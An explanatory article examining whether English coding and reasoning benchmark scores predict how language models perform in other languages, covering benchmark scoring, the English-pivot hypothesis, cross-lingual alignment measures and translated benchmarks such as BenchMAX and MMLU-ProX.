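# Do English Coding and Reasoning Benchmarks Predict How Language Models Perform in Other Languages?

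## What benchmarks measure, and why the best-known ones are in English

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. People use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and developers publish a new model's scores when they release it. Most of the best-known benchmarks are in English and test either coding, where the model writes or repairs software, or reasoning, where it solves problems in mathematics or science. A bank in Seoul or a ministry in Nairobi that picks a model by its published scores therefore assumes that results in English hold for work in Korean or Swahili. Researchers disagree about how safe that assumption is.

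The target language is the language other than English in which a model is tested. The English gap is the model's score in English minus its score on the same tasks in the target language. A model that solves 80 of 100 problems in English and 65 of them in Hindi has a gap of 15 points. The gap only makes sense on a parallel benchmark, which has the same items in every language, usually translated from English. A native benchmark consists of items that people wrote or collected in the target language, so it has no English version to compare scores with.

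### Scoring a coding task

The standard design comes from SWE-bench, which turns old bug reports into test tasks. According to the SWE-bench website, the original set has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, and a smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 that passed human review.

Each task is based on a problem that a user of a real project reported (in an "issue") and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from just before the fix. It works as an agent, which means it uses tools such as a command line over many steps to open files, run the program, edit the code and try again. When it stops, a scoring program runs a set of tests that the model has not seen.

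Some of these are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the human programmer's fix is in place. They check that the problem is gone. The rest are pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix. They check that a repair hasn't broken something else. If a calendar program crashes on 29 February, for example, a fail-to-pass test would feed it that date, and the pass-to-pass tests would feed it ordinary dates that it already handled. The attempt counts only if every test passes, and nobody has to read the code to grade it.

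The main result reported is usually the pass rate, or pass@1, which is the share of single attempts that succeed. Other counting rules give quite different numbers. In *Longtail-SWE*, Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 three attempts at each of 202 repair tasks. It succeeded in 81.5% of attempts, solved 89.1% of the tasks at least once, and solved 73.8% of them all three times.

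Hidden tests can also be wrong. Some reject a correct repair, for instance because they require a function name that the issue never mentioned, and others accept a faulty one. Dobrovolskii and colleagues had three AI judges approve every task before the evaluation. They then used 5,688 stored attempts to look for remaining defects, and still had to remove 35 of 237 tasks. So a coding score contains some error even before the language changes.

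### Scoring a reasoning task

A reasoning task ends in an answer that a program can check, such as a number, a formula or the letter of a multiple-choice option. For example, a question might ask how many ways eight people can sit round a table if only their order around it matters. The model writes out its steps and finishes with 5,040. The scoring program extracts that final answer and compares it with the stored one, and it has to treat equivalent forms such as 3/4 and 0.75 as equal. It normally ignores the steps, so a model can get full credit for reaching 5,040 through a bad argument, or none if it reasons well but makes a mistake in the last multiplication.

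The instruction language, in which the user states the task, can differ from the reasoning language, in which the model writes its intermediate steps. A model that takes a question in Korean, reasons in English and returns 5,040 gets the same score as if it had reasoned in Korean and returned the same answer. Code works the same way, since the tests run only on the program. Neither kind of score measures whether the explanation that a Korean user reads is clear, natural, or even in Korean.

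### What companies publish

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model from November 2026, lists two coding tests at the top of its results table. The model scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2. Twelve more tests follow, on subjects including cybersecurity, protein design and robotics. No row gives a result for a human language other than English.

The same is true of OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which has nine groups of results and six rows for coding alone. Its reasoning scores also show saturation, which means that the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. The model got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All six models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA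 Diamond. A buyer can't use a saturated English test to determine which of the leading models is better for English, let alone for Vietnamese.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, is unusual because it lists multilingual performance among the things evaluated but has no row for it in the results table. Four coding tests come directly after the prices and a composite index. The card's only multilingual figure comes from a safety check, which measures whether the model breaks content rules in several languages. Google DeepMind refers readers to a separate page for additional benchmarks, and the missing row doesn't prove that nobody ran a multilingual test, but the table does show which results the company thinks will sell the model.

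The three companies do not state the language of the tests in their tables. But all three tables include a test with Terminal-Bench in its name, and *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) describes the original Terminal-Bench as English-only, along with SWE-bench and another coding test, LiveCodeBench.

### Why code and mathematics, and why English

Code and mathematics dominate benchmarks because their answers are easy to check. Once a set of hidden tests exists, a computer can run it on thousands of attempts, and checking a mathematical answer can be as simple as comparing two numbers. Open-ended work needs a grader. OpenAI used another of its models, GPT-5.4, to grade the answers in HealthBench Professional, a test on medical questions. A benchmark of business letters in Turkish would need a human or machine grader with good Turkish, and defensible criteria for a good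 letter.

These tasks are also useful for training because they are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and a reward for success adjusts its behaviour, so developers want tasks where a program can check for success. *Intern-S2-Preview* (Intern-S2-Preview Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes training of this kind under "verifiable objectives", with practice tasks that the team built partly from coding and terminal benchmarks.

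None of this requires English, since the answer would still be 5,040 if the question were in Swahili. The best-known coding benchmarks are in English because benchmark authors take their tasks from open-source software, whose code is public and whose developers mostly talk to each other in English.

The best measurement of this comes from GitHub, where much open-source work takes place. Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu (2026), in *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here*, collected 9.14 billion messages from January 2015 to May 2025, kept the 1.7 billion that contained natural language text, and ran a language detector over them. They discarded messages for which the detector's confidence was below 0.9. The non-English share rose from 4.2% in 2015 to 11.3% in 2025. Among non-English languages, Chinese had the largest average share over the decade, at 3.8%, and Korean grew fastest,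 from 0.3% of messages in early 2015 to 5.2% in May 2025.

The true non-English share is probably higher, because the study concentrates on languages in non-Latin scripts. It does not rank Spanish or Portuguese, although Brazil has one of the fastest-growing groups of contributors. The count also includes some spam. In December 2020 the non-English share jumped to 27.1%, which Bhuiyan and colleagues trace to a wave of Chinese gambling adverts. But the share kept rising in the years after that spike. Even a generous upward correction would probably leave English in the majority.

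Inside code, programmers increasingly use their own language for comments (notes that explain the code to other people) and text strings (which include the messages a program shows its users), but they rarely use it for the names of variables and other parts of a program. The share of files with non-English comments rose from 3.6% to 11.9%, and the share with non-English strings rose from 3.2% to 9.6%. The share with non-English names rose only from 0.14% to 0.28%. Bhuiyan and colleagues attribute the rarity of non-English names to tools that long handled non-Latin names badly and to the nuisance of switching keyboards mid-line. A coding task in Korean would therefore usually come with code whose names are in English.

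### Two meanings of "multilingual"

The "Multilingual" in SWE-bench Multilingual refers to programming languages. The benchmark has 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine of them, including Java, Rust, Go and C, and it uses the same fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass scoring as the original SWE-bench. Its creator, Kabir Khandpur, started from the 100 most-starred GitHub projects in these languages (a star is GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and kept those whose primary human language was English. Selecting by stars may itself favour English, since Bhuiyan and colleagues found that projects with discussion mainly in English tend to get more stars.

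Software engineering researchers commonly use "multilingual" to mean covering several programming languages. Zan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-SWE-bench*, call their benchmark multilingual because it includes languages other than Python. Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, label Python-only results "monolingual". Dobrovolskii and colleagues cover 13 less common programming languages, from Clojure to Swift, and exclude any task that requires understanding a human language other than English.

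Ahmad and colleagues list results for several models on both SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 80.9% to 76.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 76.2% to 65.0%. GPT-5.2 was ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5 on the Python tasks, 80.0% to 77.8%, and slightly behind it on the others, 72.0% to 73.3%. The human language is the same in both benchmarks, so these differences don't show how models perform outside English. The tasks also differ, so some of the drop may reflect harder tasks. A Korean company that writes its software in Rust can learn something from these results about how models handle Rust, but not about how they handle Korean.

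### Three things "predict" can mean

When someone claims that English scores predict scores in another language, they may mean that the model will get the same score there. They may mean that models will come in the same order. Or they may only mean that the best model in English will be the best in the other language. An invented example shows how far apart these claims can be. Five models take a test in English and the same test in language X:

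| Model | English | Language X | English gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| B | 85 | 72 | 13 |
| C | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| D | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| E | 40 | 25 | 15 |

The usual summary is the Pearson correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that says how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With x for the English scores, y for the scores in X, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is:

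r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here the averages are 71 and 55.6, and the formula gives 1,662 / √(1,720 × 1,633.2), or about 0.99. That is close to perfect. The rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and asks only how far the two tests put the models in the same order. With d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models, and provided there are no ties, it is:

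ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Models A and B swap places, so each has a d of 1 and the others have 0. The result is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Both correlations are very high, even though models score an average of 15.4 points lower in language X than in English. A correlation does not depend on the level of the scores, so if every model scored another 20 points lower in language X, both correlations would stay the same. But the level matters to some users. For example, a hospital that will only use a model with a score of at least 80 has three candidates in English and none in language X.

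The best model is also different, so a buyer who goes by the English column picks A and gets 70 where B would have given 72. That loss is small and may not be real, because on a benchmark of 300 tasks, a score of around 70 has a standard error of about 2.6 points from the choice of tasks alone. But the same rank correlation of 0.9 could hide a much larger loss, since swapping the top two models lowers it by the same amount whether they are 2 points apart or 20.

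Most buyers would never consider D or E. Among A, B and C alone, the Pearson correlation falls to about 0.65 and the rank correlation to 0.5. Including the two weak models raised the correlation because they widened the range of scores, and any two tests are likely to rank a model with 40 points below one with 90. Studies that include many old or small models tend to report high correlations for this reason, and those correlations are a poor guide for choosing between the current leaders.

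### Three positions

One view is that English scores predict performance in other languages, because skill at code or mathematics is mostly the same whatever the language of the question. Another is that the field should translate tests into many languages, so that a model's scores can be compared on identical tasks. A third is that each language needs tests written in it, because a translated test still has the problems, data and conventions of an English-speaking place.

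## The view that English scores carry over to other languages

The argument for relying on English scores is that the underlying task is the same in any language. To repair a payroll program, a model has to work out what the program does, whether the bug report is in English or Thai. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, a Google study, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) use "capability transfer" to describe the ideal, in which a model applies mathematical reasoning learnt from English text equally well to a question in Swahili, and only the wording of the steps and the answer changes. They add that nothing guarantees this in practice.

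If transfer works, a model can learn mathematics from English text and needs only enough Swahili to understand the question and express the answer. In *MEXA*, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) describe English as a "rising tide that raises all ships", provided that the model has linked the other languages to English well enough.

Results across many languages give this view some support. In *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, larger Qwen models did steadily better than smaller ones, and the general-purpose Gemma-3-27B was the best open model, with strong results in nearly every language. Babel and Sailor2, which target particular groups of languages, improved in those languages but often got worse in others. GPT-4o did well in all 61 languages, although its scores in Tagalog and Burmese were notably lower than in English.

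Such drops are compatible with this view if every model loses about the same amount, because the English ranking then still holds. Relying on that ranking is more a working assumption among buyers than a claim researchers defend. Kargaran and colleagues themselves want language- and culture-specific benchmarks for questions whose right answer varies by place.

### English as a pivot

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The pivot hypothesis is that the middle layers work with representations close to English even when the input and output are in another language.

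In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2, an open model from Meta whose training text was 89.7% English. They showed it four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur", and had it supply the Chinese. To examine the intermediate steps, they used the logit lens, which takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the step that normally converts the model's final vector into a word. The result is the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

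In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The probability of the English word "flower" rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70.

Wendler and colleagues interpret their results to mean that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much more English. They think it is too simple to say that the model translates into English, solves the task and translates back, because much of the information in the middle-layer vectors has no direct effect on the choice of the next word, and the logit lens cannot detect it.

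That experiment used single words with one right answer. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four open models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English first, but "du" and "le" did not. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while grammatical words mostly didn't in Llama and Aya-23. The share of words that did so also varied by model. In Mandarin, where no word can pass for English because of its spelling, it was 71% for Gemma 2, which the study lists as trained on English alone, and 41% for Aya-23, trained on 23 languages.

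Finding an English word in a middle layer doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Schut and colleagues also intervened. They built steering vectors, which push a model's output towards a topic. For example, subtracting the vector for "hate" from the vector for "love" gives a direction, v, that they can add to the model's internal state, h, with a strength γ:

v = h(love) − h(hate), then h ← h + γv

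They made such vectors from text in five languages and tested which ones got the model to write a sensible sentence containing the intended word. The English vectors generally worked best, even when both the prompt and the output were in another language. If the middle layers were neutral between languages, the language a vector came from should have made little difference.

In another test, they blended the models' internal states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch. The models answered about as accurately as before, and the main change was the language of the answer. This suggests that the models use one representation of the fact for both languages.

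Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the evidence that best fits the claim about stronger models. When its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness activated each time. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another. But the study compared only two models on short texts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now old.

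Models may form the shared space even without English text. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and one model on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese. In all the 12-layer models, including the one without English, the languages shared the most features in the middle layers.

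They then asked why models with shared middle layers still do worse outside English, and found two causes. The program that splits text into tokens cut many Arabic words into small fragments, which the early layers had to reassemble. In the late layers, the features that turn a concept into a word of the target language were weak. These models had at most 178 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than commercial models have.

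If this picture is right, models that work in another language lose performance mostly in reading the question and writing the answer. Coding tasks and mathematics problems need very little writing in the target language. The view is therefore strongest for these tasks, which dominate English benchmarks, and weaker for tasks such as writing a business letter in Turkish. However, evidence of an English pivot does not show how large the loss is, and Schut and colleagues treat the same English-centred processing as a reason why models perform worse in other languages.

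### MEXA

If models do their main work close to English, they should do best in languages whose sentences end up close to their English translations. Kargaran and colleagues turned this idea into a score that anyone with access to a model's internals can calculate:

1. Take about 100 sentences that exist in both English and the target language. Kargaran and colleagues used 100 from FLORES-200, a set of professionally checked translations, and 103 Bible verses.
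2. Run each sentence through the model. At every layer, average the vectors of its tokens into one vector for the sentence. Later tokens get more weight, because the model has processed more of the sentence by the time it reaches them.
3. At each layer, compute the similarity between every target-language sentence and every English one. The measure is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
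4. Give a sentence pair a 1 if the two translations are closer to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language, and a 0 otherwise. The layer's score is the share of 1s.
5. Average the scores of all the layers.

With n for the number of sentence pairs and c_ij for the similarity between target-language sentence i and English sentence j, the score for one layer is:

μ = (number of sentences i for which c_ii is larger than every c_ij and c_ji with j ≠ i) / n

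An invented example with three sentences in Swahili:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili 1 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Swahili 3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Pairs 1 and 3 pass. Pair 2 fails because the second Swahili sentence is closer to the third English sentence than to its own translation, so the layer scores 2/3. Comparing translations with mismatched sentences matters because in some languages even unrelated sentences have high similarity to English. For the first Gemma model, MEXA scores correlated at 0.93 with results on a reading test, compared with 0.77 for the plain average similarity of translated pairs.

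Kargaran and colleagues compared MEXA with scores on three multiple-choice tests: Belebele, which tests reading comprehension, and translated versions of MMLU and ARC, which test academic knowledge and school science. Across nine open models, the Pearson correlation averaged 0.90, with 0.93 for the FLORES sentences and 0.88 for the Bible verses.

This is good evidence that a model tends to perform better in languages it links closely to English. If Llama 3.1 places German closer to English than it places Yoruba, for example, it will probably do better in German. But the evidence doesn't show which of several models will do best in a given language, which is what a buyer needs to know. MEXA also needs sentences in each target language, so it is an easier substitute for a full test in that language, but it doesn't justify looking only at English. And the correlation could arise partly because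 languages with more training text have both closer links to English and better scores.

The tests were also narrow. None required the model to write code, work through a long problem or produce text in the target language. All nine models date from 2023 or 2024, and most have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The scores that Kargaran and colleagues published for Belebele allow a more direct check of the buyer's assumption:

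| Model | English (%) | Average of other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.8 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 86.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 84.7 | 56.3 |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 83.9 | 44.6 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | 77.1 | 36.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 30.3 |
| Llama 1 7B | 41.6 | 27.6 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, except that Llama 3 8B and Gemma 1 swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.98. The best model in English also has the highest average score across the other languages.

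The gaps between models are much less stable. Gemma 1 and Mistral are less than a point apart in English but almost 12 points apart in other languages, which Kargaran and colleagues attribute to Mistral's weaker alignment with English. A buyer who saw only the English scores would reasonably consider the two models equal and choose the cheaper one. The wide range of models also raises the rank correlation, and an average over more than 100 languages can hide a different ranking in any one of them.

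### Newer models and translation

In August 2026, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues tested the idea on newer models in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*. The paper's subtitle, "Is English Enough?", refers to whether alignment with English is enough to predict performance, not whether English test scores are. The team compared 27 ways of measuring alignment in 44 languages, using two versions each of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3.

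Alignment with English again predicted which languages a model handled well. On a task of sorting texts into seven topics, the best measure of alignment had a correlation of 0.68 with scores for Gemma 3 and 0.97 for Ministral 3, both in their instruction-tuned versions (trained to follow requests). On Belebele, the best correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.97. These figures are somewhat inflated, because no single measure was best in every case and Al Ali and colleagues chose the best of the 27 for each model after seeing the results.

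Translation gave them a sharper test of the pivot. Suppose a model translates from Korean to Arabic. If it works directly between the two, the quality should depend on how closely it aligns Korean with Arabic. If it goes through something like English, what should matter is how closely it aligns each of them with English. Al Ali and colleagues combined the three alignments and searched for the weights that best predicted quality:

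α × (source–English) + β × (English–target) + (1 − α − β) × (source–target)

They compared quality across target languages by measuring how much more probable the translation became once the model had seen the source sentence, because the usual score, which counts matching characters, is hard to compare between languages such as Chinese and Italian. The best weight for the direct link between source and target was zero or close to it, and at most 12% for the Qwen and Gemma models. So the two links to English contained nearly all the useful information.

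The result was less clear with the usual character-based score, which allowed a comparison of only the source–English and source–target links. In that comparison, the direct source–target link got most of the weight in both Gemma models. Closely related languages were a clearer exception. For seven mutually intelligible pairs, the direct link got 84% to 88% of the weight, which suggests that models don't go through English when translating between such similar languages, but this covers only 14 translation directions. Another limitation is that the alignment sentences came from the same body of text as the main tasks, though the translation correlations mostly held up on a second dataset.

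Al Ali and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and tested neither code nor mathematics. Their study strengthens the account of how models connect languages, but it does not show whether an English coding score is a good guide for a programmer who works in Korean.

### What the view predicts

The view makes several predictions that can turn out to be wrong:

- **The English gap on code and mathematics should be small in the strongest models.** It should also shrink as models improve. Peter and colleagues report that it nearly vanished for the best models on a corrected mathematics benchmark.
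- **Models that tie in English should tie elsewhere.** Large differences between such models in Thai or Swahili would mean that English scores leave out something a buyer needs to know, as they did for Gemma 1 and Mistral.
- **Reasoning in English should do little harm.** If the middle layers already work close to English, a model that writes its steps in English should do at least as well as one that writes them in the user's language.
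- **The rest of the task should matter little.** Translating an agent's tools and data as well as the request should cost little extra, and English scores should predict reliability as well as average success. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, found correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between English and five Asian languages for average success, but only 0.49 to 0.88 for consistency over repeated attempts.

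## The view that the same test should be translated into many languages

Checking those predictions requires comparable scores in other languages. Suppose a model gets 80% on an American law exam and 65% on a Korean one. It may be worse at Korean, it may know less Korean law, or the Korean exam may be harder. The main argument for parallel benchmarks is that when a model answers the same questions in both languages, a difference in score has to come from the language or from errors in the translation.

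The other argument is cost. Hard English tests already exist, and translating a question is much cheaper than paying an expert to write a new one. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) put 11,829 exam questions into 28 languages for nearly $80,000, or about 24 cents per translated question, including the cost of running the models tested. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) accepts that tasks written in the target language capture local detail better, but uses translation because writing new tasks for each language takes so much labour.

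The case for translating tests is strongest for skills that shouldn't depend on language, such as mathematics and coding. In *BenchMAX*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) agree with people who rely on English scores that these skills shouldn't vary by language, but they want to measure whether models perform as well in other languages as in English.

### How to build a parallel benchmark

BenchMAX covers English and 16 other languages, including Spanish, Korean, Swahili and Telugu. Its construction shows how much work lies behind a careful translation.

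The team first chose tests of general skills: following instructions, writing code, solving mathematics and science problems, using tools, finding facts in long documents, and translating. They preferred tasks where the model writes its own answer, because multiple-choice tests do not fully measure how well a model produces text. For science they chose GPQA over the better-known MMLU because other researchers had found many errors in MMLU's answer key. They also dropped items that make sense in only some languages, such as an instruction to answer in capital letters, which Chinese does not have.

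Google Translate produced the first draft of most items. The team used GPT-4o for items whose conditions were hard to separate from the rest of the text, and instructed it to keep those conditions intact.

Huang and colleagues replaced the parts of an item that had to stay unchanged with placeholders, then restored them after translation. Other parts had to be translated, and the scoring program had to be updated to match. For example, one task asks for an advert that avoids the words "mileage" and "fuel", so the scoring program for the Chinese version has to check for the Chinese words that the translator used. To identify those words, they put markup tags around the two English words, ran the translation, and extracted the text between the tags. Without tags, they recovered 68% of such keywords in each of the four languages they tried. With one kind of tag they recovered 88% to 93%, and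 trying a second kind where the first had failed raised this to between 90% and 95%.

Three native speakers then corrected each item separately. For specialised subjects such as science, the speakers needed at least a bachelor's degree. A program checked that the conditions still held, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored the translation and explained its errors. Items that failed went back for another round, and every dataset went through at least three rounds. Humans did not correct the long documents.

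That left three corrected versions of each item. Huang and colleagues first asked a fourth native speaker to choose, but the speaker tended to pick whichever version came first, perhaps because all three were good. They used GPT-4o-mini instead. It compared two versions, then compared the winner with the third, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. They then released the data and code.

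One weakness is that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B were both used to make the test and then evaluated on it. If a model scores higher on text worded the way it would word it, this gives both models a small advantage.

To see whether the effort mattered, the team compared the finished items with plain machine translations. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over the languages:

| Task | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini | Full process |
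|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 66.9 | 53.5 | 76.2 |
| Completing a function in code | 47.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Science questions | 33.7 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Choosing the right tool | 23.0 | 43.7 | 44.3 |

Google Translate translated specialised text and conditions poorly, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes followed the instructions in an item instead of translating them. Huang and colleagues conclude that careless translation makes models look worse than they are. That is surely right for these failures, though a higher score doesn't by itself prove that a translation is better. On science questions, using three native speakers and several rounds of checking raised scores by less than a point compared with GPT-4o-mini's translations alone.

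### Three other ways of translating

MMLU is a large set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US law. Three of the main parallel benchmarks are derived from it.

OpenAI's version, MMMLU, covers 14 languages. *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages* (Makaryan, 2024) reports that the company hired professional human translators for the whole test set. To cover many more languages, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) combined several methods in *Global MMLU*. They ran MMLU through Google Translate into 41 languages and had paid editors and volunteers correct part of the output. They chose Google Translate over a language model partly because language models tend to favour text they generated. For ten languages they used OpenAI's human translations, while sixteen languages have only machine translation.

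Xuan and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to translate MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, so blind guessing scores about 10% rather than 25%. Claude reviewed and revised each translation, and a model from OpenAI then looked for serious errors. Two professional translators per language rated a sample of 280 questions for accuracy, fluency and completeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average accuracy was 4.70 in Chinese, 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. This check covered 15 languages, and 13 others, including Arabic, Hindi and Russian, had no expert review.

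| Benchmark | Languages | Questions per language | Translation | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMAX | 17 | 164 to 800 in each main task | Google Translate or GPT-4o | Three native speakers on nearly every item |
| MMMLU | 14 | About 14,000 | Professional translators | Human from the start |
| Global-MMLU | 42 | About 14,000 | Google Translate and MMMLU | Varies by language |
| MMLU-ProX | 29 | 11,829 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sample of 280 in 15 languages |

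Human translation is no longer clearly better than machine translation. When Xuan and colleagues had native speakers translate their Japanese sample from scratch, professional raters gave the human translations 4.24 for accuracy and Claude's 4.60. The humans scored lower because the questions demanded knowledge of many specialised fields. *MuBench*, whose items GPT-4o translated, compares its translations with those in MMMLU on 100 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o averaged 4.71 for preserving meaning, and OpenAI's human translators averaged 4.74. GPT-4o did clearly worse in Chinese and slightly better in Spanish. Neither comparison covered an African language, and machine translation is probably weaker in those languages.

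People still adapt some benchmarks themselves. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes how the European Commission's translation service worked with master's students to adapt MMLU to 11 European languages.

A translated test becomes dated when its source does. In early 2025, the best model in BenchMAX averaged only 47.4% on its science questions, which are translated from GPQA, but even the hardest part of GPQA is now saturated in English. The translations can still be useful after that, because when a model scores near the maximum in English, its mistakes in Telugu are easier to attribute to the language.

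### The gaps that translated tests find

Xuan and colleagues tested 36 models, all from 2025 or earlier. They summarise the result as gaps of up to 24.3 points between languages. That number equals the distance between DeepSeek-R1's score in French and Indonesian (81.3%) and its score in Yoruba (57.0%). It is therefore not an English gap, and many models had much larger ones:

| Model | English | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba | Wolof |
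|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking mode) | 80.7 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 49.3 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 74.5 | 71.9 | 53.4 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| o4-mini | 73.7 | 71.8 | 66.9 | 54.9 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7 | 55.4 | 49.0 | 31.6 | 28.5 |

The first three models are within 1.2 points of each other in English, so if English scores carry over, the models should also be close in other languages. They are roughly close in Hindi and Swahili, with a spread of just over 4 points. In Wolof, the spread is almost 22 points, and the model that leads in English comes last of the three.

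Some of the scores can't reflect language ability. InternLM3-8B scored 0.0% in Czech, although guessing would have given it about 10% and it scored 28.9% in Serbian. The scoring program most likely couldn't find its Czech answers. GPT-4o scored 59.9% in English and 70.4% in Vietnamese, which also suggests a problem with the answer format or the test run.

Kim and colleagues give results for models from 2026. GAIA is a benchmark for agents, with questions that require web searches, calculations or reading files. The team had linguists correct machine translations of 165 tasks in five languages, and in places replaced American details with local ones:

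| Model | English | German | Portuguese | Hindi | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 63.6 | 64.8 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 58.2 | 60.0 | 62.4 | 47.3 |

On the uncorrected translations, the same models had scored 10.9 to 32.7 points lower. Even after correction, they scored below their English results by between 3.1 points (GPT-5.4 in German) and 30.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic). Claude had the best English score, but Gemini beat or tied it in all five other languages. With 165 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so none of those wins is strong evidence on its own. Claude's average gap of 19.4 points, against 8.4 for GPT-5.4, is harder to attribute to chance. However, all five of Claude's gaps are measured from the same English score, so a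 lucky result in English would have widened them all.

Larger models don't reliably have smaller gaps. To compare them, Huang and colleagues averaged the gap over all the target languages:

GAP = Σ max(s(en) − s(l), 0) / (n − 1)

Here s(en) is the English score, s(l) is the score in language l, and n is the number of languages including English. The larger model in a pair usually scored higher overall, but in most model families it had the smaller GAP on only slightly more than half of the tasks. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a smaller GAP than the 27-billion-parameter version on most tasks.

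The formula counts a language as zero if the model does better in it than in English. A model that scores 50% in English, 53% in Korean and 47% in Telugu therefore gets a GAP of 1.5 points, although its average score outside English is also 50%. Qwen2.5, for example, did better on the science questions in Korean than in English. Random variation alone will also produce a positive GAP, especially on a test with few items.

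### Comparing answers item by item

Parallel items also show whether a model succeeds on the same questions in each language. Suppose it gets 70 of 100 right in English and 70 in Thai. It may have solved the same 70 in both languages, or as few as 40 of the same questions. In the first case, it probably lacks the knowledge to answer the other 30 in any language. In the second, it solved 30 questions only in English and another 30 only in Thai, so it often has the necessary knowledge but can't use it in both languages. Tests with different questions in each language can't distinguish these cases.

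*MuBench* uses a measure called multilingual consistency, or MLC. For N questions and two languages l and l′, it is:

MLC(l, l′) = (number of questions where the model picks the same option in l and l′) / N

GPT-4o gave the same answer in English and another language an average of 94% of the time on an easy set of school science questions, 70% on MMLU, and 47% on MMLU-Pro. These figures count choosing the same wrong option as agreement. On questions as hard as those in MMLU-Pro, a user who switches from English to another language would get a different answer about half the time.

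Most models' answers agreed more between English and another language than between the average pair of languages. This fits the evidence that models do much of their internal processing in a form close to English. Answers also agreed strongly between related languages, and exceptionally often between Croatian and Serbian.

A bad model can also be highly consistent. The smallest Gemma 3 model gave matching answers across languages 86% of the time on MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. But its accuracy was 33%, the same as guessing among three options, so it was probably giving the same answer to nearly everything. *MuBench* therefore recommends reading consistency together with accuracy.

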